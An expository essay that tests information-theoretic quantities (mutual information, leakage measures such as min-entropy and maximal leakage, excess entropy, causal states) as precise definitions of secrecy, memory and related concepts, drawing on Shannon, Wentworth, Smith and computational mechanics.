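# Information measures as candidate "true names" for agency, memory and complexity

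## True names and the basic quantities of information theory

Many arguments about minds, organisms and machines depend on exactly what words such as "memory", "complexity", "information flow" and "agency" mean. Nobody can settle whether a cell remembers its past, or whether a piece of software contains an agent, without first deciding what would count as memory or agency. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), provides quantities with exact definitions. Some researchers hope that a few of these quantities will define such words precisely.

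The term "True Name" comes from John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he used it for a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working even when somebody optimises hard against it. Most measures stop working under that pressure. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to total weight, and it made things more like lumps of steel. Either measure would have been a tolerable guide to useful nails as long as nobody had a reason to push it up. This is Goodhart's law: a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target.

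Wentworth also described a true name as a formulation that generalises to new cases as intended. Goodhart's law then describes one way a proxy can fail to generalise, since optimisation creates situations unlike those that suggested the proxy. This wording is probably more useful for a concept like memory, because a definition of memory can fail without anyone gaming it, for example when it is applied to an ant colony instead of a person.

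Wentworth thinks the search for true names can succeed because not every measure is an imperfect proxy. His example is mutual information, since zero mutual information between a radio signal and a secret rules out a leak, while zero correlation does not. He accepts that people can sometimes manage without a true name. Competing sellers and their reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But he argues that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, because without the theory it is hard to tell which parts of a working arrangement make it work.

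The idea that information measures in general might be true names came later and is much less developed. In notes alongside *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, the LessWrong writer Dalcy (2024) listed reasons for studying computational mechanics, a theory of how best to predict random processes, including that it seemed to give "interesting semantics to various information measures aka True Names". Dalcy's examples were a notion of information flow, which might help to formalise boundaries, and several more obscure quantities with suggestive labels, such as "cryptic order" and "gauge information". Another writer agreed in a reply and named three quantities as more basic: entropy rate, excess entropy and statistical complexity. Each wrote only a few sentences on the matter, and neither tested a measure against the concept it is supposed to capture. Such a test requires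 some mathematics, all of which builds on one definition.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Heads is hardly news, and tails is. Information theory scores the surprise of an outcome with probability p as log₂(1/p), in units called bits, so heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* gives a handy way to think about the unit: learning a fact yields one bit each time it rules out half of the remaining probability. The entropy of a random variable X is its average surprise:

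H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

For the biased coin this is about 0.47 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

Now suppose that a friend tosses a fair coin, X, and reports the result, Y, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report the uncertainty about X is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are nine to one, whichever way the report went, so about 0.47 bits remain. Write H(X|Y) for this average remaining uncertainty. The mutual information is the reduction:

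I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here the mutual information between the toss and the report is about 0.53 bits. It is symmetric, so the toss gives as much information about the report as the report gives about the toss. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, whereas correlation can be zero even for dependent variables because it measures only linear relationships.

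Shannon gave an example that shows why counting correct digits does not measure the information a line transmits. A line carries 1,000 fair binary digits a second, and noise flips 1 in 100 of them. The mutual information between the digits sent and received is 919 bits a second, less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If noise flips half of the digits, 500 a second still arrive correctly, but the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin, and the mutual information is zero. Counting correct digits is a proxy in exactly Wentworth's sense, nearly right when the noise is low and useless at the extreme.

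The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

D(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* prove. It is not a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value. If P is a fair coin and Q is the nine-to-one coin, D(P‖Q) is about 0.74 bits and D(Q‖P) is about 0.53 bits.

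When the friend's report moves a listener from even odds to nine to one, the divergence of the new belief from the old one is 0.53 bits, the same figure as before. The match is not a coincidence, because mutual information is the average of this divergence over all possible observations. Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) builds the subject on the idea that information measures the difference between beliefs before and after an observation. When the observation settles the matter completely, the divergence is log₂(1/p), the surprise of the outcome, and its average is the entropy. Mutual information and entropy have separate formulas, but both are average divergences. Polyanskiy and Wu add that how to measure the difference depends on the context, and that other measures of dissimilarity often work better outside the classical problems. This is a reason to doubt claims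 that a Shannon quantity is the only candidate for a job.

### Channel capacity

Mutual information depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the noise. If the friend's coin is itself biased nine to one, the same one-in-ten reporting error leaves a mutual information of only about 0.21 bits, since there was less to learn. To get a number that belongs to the channel alone (the rule that turns each input into a random output) one takes the best case:

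capacity = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions of the input X

For the unreliable friend, the best input is a fair coin and the capacity is 0.53 bits per toss. Using every input equally often is not always best. In one of Shannon's examples, a channel has three symbols. One always arrives intact, but noise sometimes swaps the other two, so the best sender uses the safe symbol somewhat more often than either of the others. Without noise, the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When noise makes the two vulnerable symbols indistinguishable, they act as a single symbol and the capacity drops to 1 bit.

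### Three variables and the exclusive-or

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the mutual information of X and Y once one knows Z, averaged over the values of Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Conditioning on Z can remove the dependence between X and Y. If Z is a fair coin flip and X and Y are both copies of it, then I(X;Y) is 1 bit, but I(X;Y|Z) is 0 because Z determines both X and Y.

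Less obviously, knowing a further variable can create a dependence. Let X and Y be independent fair bits and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Four cases are equally likely:

| X | Y | Z = X xor Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the two rows where X is 0, Z is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The same holds where X is 1, so X alone gives no information about Z, and I(X;Z) = 0. But once Y is known, X determines Z, because Z equals X when Y is 0 and is the opposite of X when Y is 1. Therefore I(X;Z|Y) = 1 bit. By the same argument, every pair of the three variables is independent, yet any two determine the third.

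The natural formula for the information that three variables have in common is I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|Y). It gives 1 bit for the copied coins, which seems right, but −1 bit for the exclusive-or. An amount of shared information cannot be negative, so the formula must measure something else. Dalcy remarks elsewhere in the same notes that negative values are the first new thing to appear when one moves from two variables to three. Anyone who screens a system by testing its parts two at a time will also miss an exclusive-or.

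### The data-processing inequality

Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of Y, as when a second friend hears the first friend's report and passes it on. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

With one report, the mutual information was 0.53 bits. If the second friend also errs one time in ten, the final message is wrong 18 per cent of the time, and the mutual information falls to about 0.32 bits. No rule for rewording the first report can raise the mutual information above 0.53 bits.

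The proof relies on the fact that the information Y and Z together give about X is the same whichever is learned first, so I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) equals I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Since Z depends on X only through Y, I(X;Z|Y) is zero, and I(X;Y) therefore equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z). That last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z), and the two are equal only when Z keeps all the information Y has about X. The inequality does not apply to the exclusive-or example, because there Z takes X as a direct input.

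This is rather good evidence about the concept. Most people would expect that processing a report of an event cannot reveal more about the event than the report contained, and this follows from the definition as a theorem, although nobody built it in.

### Operational meaning

Shannon justified the logarithm and the average in the entropy formula in two ways. He listed three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and not depend on whether a choice is made in one step or in stages. The third property means, for example, that the uncertainty of a choice with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙ equals that of a fair coin toss plus half that of a choice with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. He then proved that only the entropy formula has all three properties, up to the choice of unit. But he wrote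 that this theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification lay in what the definitions imply.

They imply a set of coding theorems, which give the quantities an operational meaning by making each the answer to a practical question that can be stated without entropy. One such question is how many binary digits it takes to record a message. Consider a source that emits A, B, C and D with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. A fixed-length code uses two digits for each letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 gives shorter codewords to more common letters and averages 1.75 digits per letter, which equals the source's entropy of 1.75 bits. Shannon proved that, for any source of the kind he treated, a code can get arbitrarily close to the entropy given long enough messages, and that no code can average fewer digits than the entropy.

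The same code gives divergence a meaning. For a source where all four letters are equally common, it uses an average of 2.25 digits per letter, when 2 would be enough. The excess of 0.25 digits is exactly D(P‖Q), where P is the source's true probability distribution and Q is the one the code was built for.

Shannon showed that messages can be sent over a noisy channel with arbitrarily rare errors at any rate below the channel's capacity, but not above it. This is surprising because the obvious way to make errors rarer is to repeat the message more, which drives the rate toward zero. To prove that good codes exist below capacity, Shannon averaged the error over codes chosen at random. The average was small, so at least one of the codes had to be good, but the proof does not show which one.

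He did give one case where a sender can reach the limit exactly, using a code he credited to Hamming. The sender transmits binary digits in blocks of seven. Each block arrives either intact or with one digit wrong, and all eight possibilities are equally likely. Identifying which one occurred takes 3 bits, which leaves 4 of the 7 for the message. The sender chooses four digits freely and sets the other three so that three particular groups of four digits each contain an even number of ones. The receiver checks each group, and the pattern of failures gives the position of the wrong digit in binary.

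According to Polyanskiy and Wu, Shannon's definition was singled out as the right one because it could be used to answer rigorous questions. That is much stronger support than a plausible list of axioms, but the theorems generally require long messages and tolerance for delay, and they need a probability distribution that somebody has supplied. Shannon's own example is the digits of π. A machine that computes them has zero entropy because nothing about its output is uncertain, and no channel is needed to send them because the receiver could build the same machine. If that is impractical, the engineer may choose to ignore the rule and treat the digits as random, in which case each digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The digits are the same in both cases, but their entropy depends on how much the engineer chooses to count as known, which no formula determines.

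### Shannon's cautions

On the opening page of his 1948 paper, Shannon granted that messages often refer to things in the world, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The engineer needs to treat the message as one of a set of possible messages, since the equipment has to work for all of them. A weather warning and a random string of the same probability therefore get the same number of bits. This was sensible for telephone engineering, but measuring what a signal is about, or what it is worth to the organism that receives it, requires something more.

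By 1956, information theory was fashionable, and people were applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics. In *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial, Shannon (1956) complained that the theory's importance had been inflated beyond its accomplishments and warned that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy" would not solve everyone's problems. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some results were already promising. But he wrote that establishing an application is "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and requires slow work with hypotheses and experiments. For example, a theorem about decoders cannot establish that a human being sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, because that is a fact about human beings.

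## Secrecy: the case where mutual information fits the concept

Wentworth's chief evidence that true names exist is an example about eavesdropping. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he imagines engineers who worry that their secure electronic equipment gives off a radio signal. They design the equipment so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary later recovers information about the internal signals using fourth-order statistics, which average products of four signal values (correlation uses products of two). Wentworth argues that if the engineers had made the mutual information zero instead, no amount of effort would have helped the adversary.

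### Why zero mutual information is secrecy

A leak can have zero correlation with a secret and still share mutual information with it. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak be Y = X². The positive and negative values cancel, so the correlation between X and Y is 0. But an attacker who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 only has to guess the sign. The uncertainty about X falls from 1.585 bits to an average of 0.667, so the mutual information is 0.918 bits. The attacker's chance of guessing X correctly doubles, from one in three to two in three.

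Zero mutual information leaves no such opening, because it is equivalent to independence: P(x|y) = P(x) for every secret x and every possible output y. Suppose that an attacker receives a payoff g(x,w) for taking action w when the secret is x. After seeing y, the best expected payoff is

max over w of Σ P(x|y) g(x,w) = max over w of Σ P(x) g(x,w)

The right-hand side is what the attacker could have had without seeing the output. The argument holds whatever the attacker's computing power or goals. Zero mutual information is also necessary to ensure that no attacker gains by seeing the output. If the mutual information is above zero, some output y makes some secret x more probable than it was, and an attacker who can bet on x at the old odds now expects a profit.

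The standard example is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a fresh random key bit by exclusive-or. The mutual information between message and ciphertext is zero, for the same reason as in the earlier exclusive-or table. Wentworth says the pad was intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it.

An objection in the comments on Wentworth's post also relies on the exclusive-or. A device's electricity use, radio signal and private key could be related like the three columns of that table. Engineers who test only the radio signal would then find zero mutual information with the key, but an attacker who also reads the electricity meter would have the key. The commenter took this to refute Wentworth's claim. It seems more accurate to say that Y has to stand for everything the attacker observes, taken together, in which case the proof above still holds. But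 choosing Y correctly is a large part of the engineering problem, and the definition doesn't help with it.

### Two programs that leak

Many useful systems cannot avoid leaking some information. A password checker that rejects a guess reveals that the guess is not the password, and an election has to publish a tally that depends on the secret votes. For such systems, people need to know how bad a given leak is. In 2009, Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* examined the emerging consensus that mutual information was the right measure. Smith accepted that zero was the right number for a program that reveals nothing, but called this result "only a sanity check". It does not establish that a leak of five bits is worse than a leak of three.

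Smith's counterexample is a pair of programs. Take a secret of 16 bits, with all 65,536 values equally likely. One program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise prints the number 1. The other always prints the last three bits and nothing else. The secret fully determines the output of each program, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the output:

- all or nothing: ⅛ × 16 + ⅞ × log₂(8/7) ≈ 2.17 bits
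- last three bits: 3 bits

By this measure, the program that prints the last three bits is worse. But it leaves 13 bits of the secret unknown, so an attacker with one guess has a 1 in 8,192 chance of being right. The all-or-nothing program reveals the entire secret one time in eight.

The gap widens as the secret gets longer. Smith's general version has a secret of 8k bits and compares the all-or-nothing program with one that prints the last k + 1 bits. For the all-or-nothing program, the mutual information is about k + 0.169 bits and the chance of guessing the secret is at least 1/8. For the other program, the mutual information is higher, at k + 1 bits, but the chance is only 1/2^(7k−1). With a 64-bit secret (k = 8), the all-or-nothing program has 8.17 bits of mutual information and at least a one in eight chance of a correct guess, while the other has 9 bits and a chance of about one in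 36 quadrillion.

Mutual information goes wrong here because it is an average. The all-or-nothing program leaks 16 bits an eighth of the time and 0.19 bits the rest of the time, and the average hides the 16-bit leaks. An average suits a sender and receiver who use a channel many times, and this is the setting that gives mutual information its operational meaning. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that Shannon's theorem about noisy channels concerns the limit of many uses, whereas an attacker usually sees one output or a few.

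*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) replies to Smith that his ranking depends on the distribution of secrets. If no secret ever ends in three zeros, the all-or-nothing program always prints 1 and reveals nothing, while the other program still narrows down the secret. This is correct, and mutual information agrees with the guessing odds in this case, at 0 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 2.81 bits for the other. But the two measures still disagree in Smith's case, so his objection to mutual information stands. The reply does show that neither measure can rank two programs without a distribution of secrets.

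### Measures for particular attackers

Smith's remedy was to start from the threat and define the measure to match. Call the vulnerability of X the probability of its most likely value, which is the chance that an attacker guesses it in one try:

V(X) = max P(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) max P(x|y)

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)], the factor by which seeing the output multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, expressed in bits. For a uniformly random 16-bit secret, the two measures compare as follows.

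| What the program reveals | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 in 65,536 |
| Whether one particular password is correct | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 in 32,768 |
| The last three bits | 3 | 3 | 1 in 8,192 |
| The whole secret if it ends in 000, otherwise 1 | 2.17 | 13 | 1 in 8 |
| All but the last three bits | 13 | 13 | 1 in 8 |

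The last two rows have the same min-entropy leakage, and Smith was unsure whether they should. An attacker with eight guesses is certain to find the secret if the program reveals all but three bits, so the all-or-nothing program is much safer against that attacker. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because its attacker knows when a guess is certain to be right and can guess only then. Smith concluded that it will be hard to cover a range of threats with a single number, and defended min-entropy leakage as a measure of one basic threat.

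Smith's measure also works poorly for repeated questions. By that measure, asking whether the secret equals a given number and asking whether it is at most that number both leak 1 bit. But ten equality questions can sort the secrets into at most 11 groups, while ten well-chosen questions about size can sort them into 1,024. Mutual information works better here because it assigns a full bit to a question that halves the possibilities and almost nothing to a single password guess, which is about right for someone who can keep asking.

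Min-entropy leakage also fails in the one place where mutual information succeeds. Suppose ten people, nine men and one woman, are equally likely to have written an anonymous letter, and a witness reports the writer's sex but errs one time in ten. If the witness reports a man, the writer is very likely a man. If the witness reports a woman, the writer is equally likely to be a man or a woman. Guessing "a man" is therefore always at least as good as guessing "a woman", and the chance of being right stays at 0.9 with or without the witness. Min-entropy leakage is zero, although the report carries 0.21 bits of information about the writer's sex. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, show more generally that if one value of the secret keeps a probability of at least one half whatever the attacker sees, the output doesn't improve the attacker's chance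 of guessing the secret, yet secret and output may still be dependent.

An attacker who wants the writer's name does gain from the witness. Without the report any name has a 10 per cent chance of being right. With it, the attacker names one of the men after a report of a man and the woman after a report of a woman, and is right 18 per cent of the time. Issa and colleagues built their measure, maximal leakage, on this observation. The designer of a system seldom knows which fact about the secret an attacker is after, so they take the largest factor by which the output can multiply the chance of guessing any discrete fact that depends on the secret, including facts that depend on it only probabilistically. The search runs over infinitely many possible attackers, but the answer has a simple formula:

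maximal leakage from X to Y = log₂ Σ max P(y|x)

where the sum runs over the outputs y and the maximum over the secrets x that can occur. For the witness it is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.85 bits, and the letter-writer's name is a case that reaches this limit exactly.

Maximal leakage is zero only when the secret and the output are independent, obeys the data-processing inequality, and adds up over independent systems. It is never smaller than the mutual information, so mutual information can understate the worst case. Issa and colleagues also proved that the value stays the same if the attacker gets several guesses, chooses what to guess after seeing the output, only needs to come close, or has some other payoff. Computer scientists had already derived the same quantity by maximizing Smith's measure over distributions of the secret.

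Researchers have continued to look for other measures. Maximal leakage averages over outputs, but *pointwise* maximal leakage is computed for a single output y. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) gives it as the logarithm of the largest value of P(y|x)/P(y) over all secrets x. For Smith's all-or-nothing program, this is 16 bits on the runs that print the secret and 0.19 bits on the others. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) treats an attacker who keeps asking "Is it this one?" until the answer is yes. Mutual information also corresponds to a particular kind of attacker. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes a family of measures with a parameter α that adjusts how the attacker scores a guess. When α is 1, the score is logarithmic, as in entropy, and the measure reduces to mutual information.

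There is therefore only one definition of "no leak", but there are several ways to measure the size of a leak, each correct for some attacker. A figure in bits is incomplete without a description of the attacker.

### Whether an unreachable zero matters

A more basic objection in the comments was that engineers can neither reach zero mutual information nor check that they have reached it. Gravity alone makes any two nearby objects affect each other slightly, and there is no reason for other influences to cancel the effect exactly. Measurement cannot confirm zero either, because unrelated variables can match by chance. If two unconnected fair coins are each tossed three times, both may come up heads, heads, tails. An estimate from those tosses alone would put their mutual information at 0.918 bits, when the true figure is 0.

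Wentworth replied that Goodhart failures come from poor generalisation and that approximation by itself is harmless. Let u be the true value of each option and u′ the proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option with the highest true value and b the option with the highest proxy value. Then

u(b) ≥ u′(b) − ε ≥ u′(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is close to the true value, and the middle step holds because b maximises the proxy. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, however hard the proxy is optimised. A serious Goodhart failure requires a proxy that differs greatly from the true value at some point, and an optimiser that reaches such a point.

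Optimisers do tend to move to where a proxy stops tracking its target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth analyses a proxy that leaves out some of the features people care about, when resources are limited and every feature requires some of them. Maximising the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their lowest possible values, since any resources they use could go to the features the proxy includes. In his example, a society values happiness x and beauty y equally and can achieve any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. If the planners can measure only happiness, they end with no beauty and a total of 4.25, which is lower than many possible starting totals, though higher than some. Happiness may have tracked the total quite well while beauty stayed roughly constant. This fits Wentworth's account and the radio example, where correlation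 ignored the statistics that the adversary later exploited.

The 2ε argument is sound, but using it for secrecy requires ε to bound the defender's loss, and a small leak in bits is only sometimes a small loss. By Pinsker's inequality, an observation with mutual information I bits can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most √(I ln 2 / 2). Suppose a device has a one-in-a-million chance of printing its 128-bit key on each run, and otherwise prints nothing. The mutual information is 0.000128 bits per run, so the inequality caps the improvement at 0.7 percentage points, and the real improvement is one in a million. The owner of one device that runs once can ignore this risk. The manufacturer of a million devices should expect about one of them to print its key on its first run, and by Smith's measure the leak is about 108 bits.

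The critic also objected that finite samples cannot give even an approximate value of the mutual information with certainty. The reply in the thread was that designers do not have to work from samples, just as programmers routinely write programs that obviously stop, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. The critic responded that a programmer can read the program, whereas a physical device is to some extent a black box. I think the most useful comment in the exchange divided security failures into two groups. Engineers may overlook a channel altogether, such as the vibrations of the casing, or they may know about a channel and overlook a way to exploit it. A proof of zero mutual information rules out every exploit of the known channels, including those nobody has thought of. It does not cover overlooked channels, though it may prompt somebody to ask what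 else depends on the secret.

Other readers doubted that the example was a good guide to Wentworth's real subject, how to specify what an AI system should want. An eavesdropper is hostile and hunts for any flaw. Containing a hostile AI system would be similar, but a defender of Wentworth's programme pointed out that the programme aims to build systems that are on people's side and help to correct errors. On that view, small errors might be tolerable. But then secrecy is weaker evidence than it looks, because its proof covers everything an attacker might want, and nobody has an equivalent proof about values. The example does refute the claim that every formal measure must break under pressure, but it doesn't show how many other concepts have measures that hold up.

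### Tests for a candidate definition

Besides robustness, Wentworth offered two ways to recognise a true name. One should be able to abstract the same formula from many different instances of the concept. The "acid test" is to prove, mathematically and empirically, that systems satisfying the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Issa and colleagues had similar criteria for leakage measures. They wanted a practical guarantee that a designer could explain, few assumptions about the adversary, the usual properties of an information measure, and agreement with intuition about systems people already understand well. Together with the case of secrecy, these criteria suggest four tests for memory, complexity, agency and the other concepts.

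1. *Theorem.* Does the definition imply properties that people expect of the concept and that nobody wrote into it?
2. *Clear cases.* Does the number come out right for small systems about which everyone agrees?
3. *Rediscovery.* Have people who started from different problems arrived at the same quantity?
4. *Optimisation.* If somebody builds the system that makes the number as large or as small as possible, does that system have the concept to the same degree?

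Zero mutual information passes all four tests as a definition of secrecy. The theorem about payoffs supports it, and it classifies clear cases such as the one-time pad and the squared secret correctly. Computer scientists who analyse programs arrived at the same condition, which they call "noninterference" and which requires a program's public outputs to be independent of its secret inputs. The definition also passes the optimisation test, because even an attacker's best effort achieves nothing when mutual information is zero. However, mutual information fails the test of clear cases on Smith's two programs when it is used to measure how bad a leak is and one guess is enough. It fails the optimisation test for the same reason, since a programmer told to minimise it would choose the program that gives away the whole secret one time in eight.

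Other measures of secrecy fail in cases where mutual information still works. Issa and colleagues describe a cipher that either sends an n-bit message unchanged or flips every bit, with equal probability. An attacker trying to reconstruct the message will get half of the bits wrong on average, no better than blind guessing, so a measure based on expected errors rates the cipher as perfectly secret. But the attacker can recover the message exactly within two attempts. Mutual information gives a sensible value here, n − 1 bits.

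The tests are not equally strong. A bad measure can pass a small set of clear cases. Smith's programs were needed only because mutual information looked fine on the usual examples, such as a program that copies out the last five bits. Rediscovery is weak evidence if all the discoverers started from Shannon's formula. The optimisation test can quickly expose a bad definition, but proving that a definition will never fail requires a theorem.

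The general project is what Rudolf Carnap in 1950 called "explication", the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one, as when physicists replaced "warm" by temperature. He asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, with simplicity the least important. Similarity corresponds roughly to the test of clear cases, though Carnap allowed considerable departures from ordinary usage, as when zoologists improved on the old word "fish" by excluding whales. A fruitful concept, for Carnap, enters into many general laws or theorems. This criterion is broader than the first test above because nobody need have expected the theorems.

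Carnap's list has no equivalent of the optimisation test. A scientific concept such as temperature has to survive new experiments, but he was not thinking about someone who deliberately builds systems that satisfy the definition and defeat its purpose. He also thought it misleading to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, because the original concept is too vague to settle that. He asked only whether it is satisfactory. The phrase "true name" suggests there is one right answer, and secrecy supports that suggestion when mutual information is zero, but supports Carnap's view when it is above zero.

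### Concepts that may have no single definition

Some concepts may have no definition. Wittgenstein's example was "game". Board games, ball games and solitaire overlap, but perhaps no feature belongs to all games and only to games. If "memory" or "agency" is like this, a formula will fit some cases and misclassify others. A reader of Wentworth's post raised a similar worry about human values, which he thought were messy and contingent, as was anything one might use to point to them.

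Wentworth answered that things generally look messy until somebody finds the right description. As an undergraduate he had argued that biological systems were inherently messy, but he later decided he was wrong. He said it would count against his view if many able people with strong incentives had looked for a clean definition and failed. Another reader replied that this test is hard to apply, because people can always blame a failure on having started with the wrong concepts. That objection seems fair, since "we haven't found it yet" is compatible with almost any record of failure.

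Leakage is a good test case for the dispute because researchers have long had strong incentives to measure it well. Issa and colleagues cite a survey by Wagner and Eckhoff that sorts more than eighty privacy metrics. A large part of the disagreement among them disappears once the attacker is specified, although so many metrics look at first like a cluster. In g-leakage, a measure from computer science, a gain function g states how much each guess is worth to the attacker for each possible secret, and the leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the output increases the attacker's best expected gain. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) explains that min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exactly correct guess is worth anything, and that other choices of g describe attackers who are content to narrow the secret down to a set. The largest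 g-leakage over all gain functions is maximal leakage. These measures all quantify leakage under different assumptions about the attacker, and people disagreed partly because they did not state their assumptions.

When several measures could define a word, the word may therefore have an unstated argument, such as "leaks *to whom*" or "remembers *for what purpose*". This is worth checking before giving up on a definition, though it will not always work. Theorems connect the leakage measures, and a set of measures without such connections would be much better evidence that the concept is a cluster.

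## Memory: what a process carries from its past to its future

People say that a cell, a river or a market has a memory when its past affects what it does next. Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1980s, makes this idea precise by treating a system, whatever it is made of, as a process. A process is an endless sequence of random observations ..., X₋₂, X₋₁, X₀, X₁, ... whose statistics do not change with time. The past is everything before X₀, and the future is X₀ and everything after it. Several quantities link the two, and each could be considered the process's memory. These quantities often differ because predicting a process and imitating it require different amounts of memory.

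### Entropy rate and excess entropy

Let H(L) be the entropy of a block of L consecutive observations. The difference H(L) − H(L−1) is the uncertainty about the next observation for someone who has just seen the L − 1 before it. It never rises as L grows, and its limit is the entropy rate:

h = lim [H(L) − H(L−1)]

The entropy rate h is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a pattern that repeats forever. It has the same operational meaning as entropy. Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010) point out in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* that Shannon's theorem lets an engineer compress a long record of L observations to about hL bits without error.

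The entropy rate measures the uncertainty that remains when the whole past is known, so memory has to be something else. The obvious candidate is the excess entropy, the mutual information between past and future:

E = I(past; future) = Σ [H(L) − H(L−1) − h]

The sum runs over L = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, prove that the two forms are equal. At first, each symbol surprises an observer who starts with no record more than it would surprise someone who had seen the whole past, and E is the total of this extra surprise. They also call E the "cost of amnesia", because an observer who suddenly lost track of the process would face the same extra surprise.

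E gives the right answer in the clear cases. A coin has an E of 0, however biased it is, because no toss depends on earlier ones. A pattern that repeats every p steps has an E of log₂ p, which is exactly the information needed to locate the process in its cycle. Other researchers have also rediscovered E, and Crutchfield and Feldman list their names for it, including "stored information", "effective measure complexity" and "predictive information". This rediscovery is fairly weak evidence in E's favour, since those researchers all started from Shannon's entropy.

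E does less well on the optimisation test, because an engineer who wanted a very large E could build a clock. A clock that repeats its pattern every million steps has an E of about 20 bits, yet it keeps no record of anything that has happened to it. E measures everything in the past that helps predict the future, whether that is a record of events or a regular rhythm.

### Causal states

The amount of information that a process's past and future share does not specify what to store in order to predict the future. Two small processes illustrate the problem. The Golden Mean process emits 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and after a 0, it always emits a 1. It is named for the golden ratio because the number of sequences it allows grows by roughly that factor with each extra symbol. The Even process emits 1s only in blocks of even length.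 Whenever the current block has even length, it emits either a 0 or another pair of 1s, with equal probability.

The last symbol is enough to predict the Golden Mean process. All pasts that end in 1 give the same prediction of the future, as do all pasts that end in 0, so there are two groups of pasts. The Even process also has two groups, but the last symbol does not always separate them. They differ in whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be 1.

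These groups are the causal states. In general, two pasts x and x′ belong to the same causal state when

P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

for the whole future and not only for the next symbol. When a new symbol arrives, the old causal state and the symbol together determine the new causal state, because two pasts that predict alike still predict alike once the same symbol has been added to both. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon-machine.

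| Process | Causal state | Share of the time | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Mean | last symbol was 1 | 2/3 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Golden Mean | last symbol was 0 | 1/3 | always 1 |
| Even | even number of 1s since the last 0 | 2/3 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Even | odd number of 1s since the last 0 | 1/3 | always 1 |

Both processes enter the second state only from the first, with probability 1/2. If q is the share of time spent in the first state, then 1 − q = q/2, so q is 2/3. The next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty in the first state and none in the second, so h is 2/3 of a bit for both processes.

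The statistical complexity C is the entropy of the causal states. In both processes the states have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so C is 0.918 bits.

No optimal predictor can get by with less, and the reason is short. Suppose that some other summary R of the past predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Two pasts with the same value of R must then give the same prediction, or R would have lost something useful. By definition, those two pasts belong to the same causal state. Anyone who knows R can therefore work out the causal state, and a variable always has at least as much entropy as anything one can work out from it:

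C = H(causal state) ≤ H(R)

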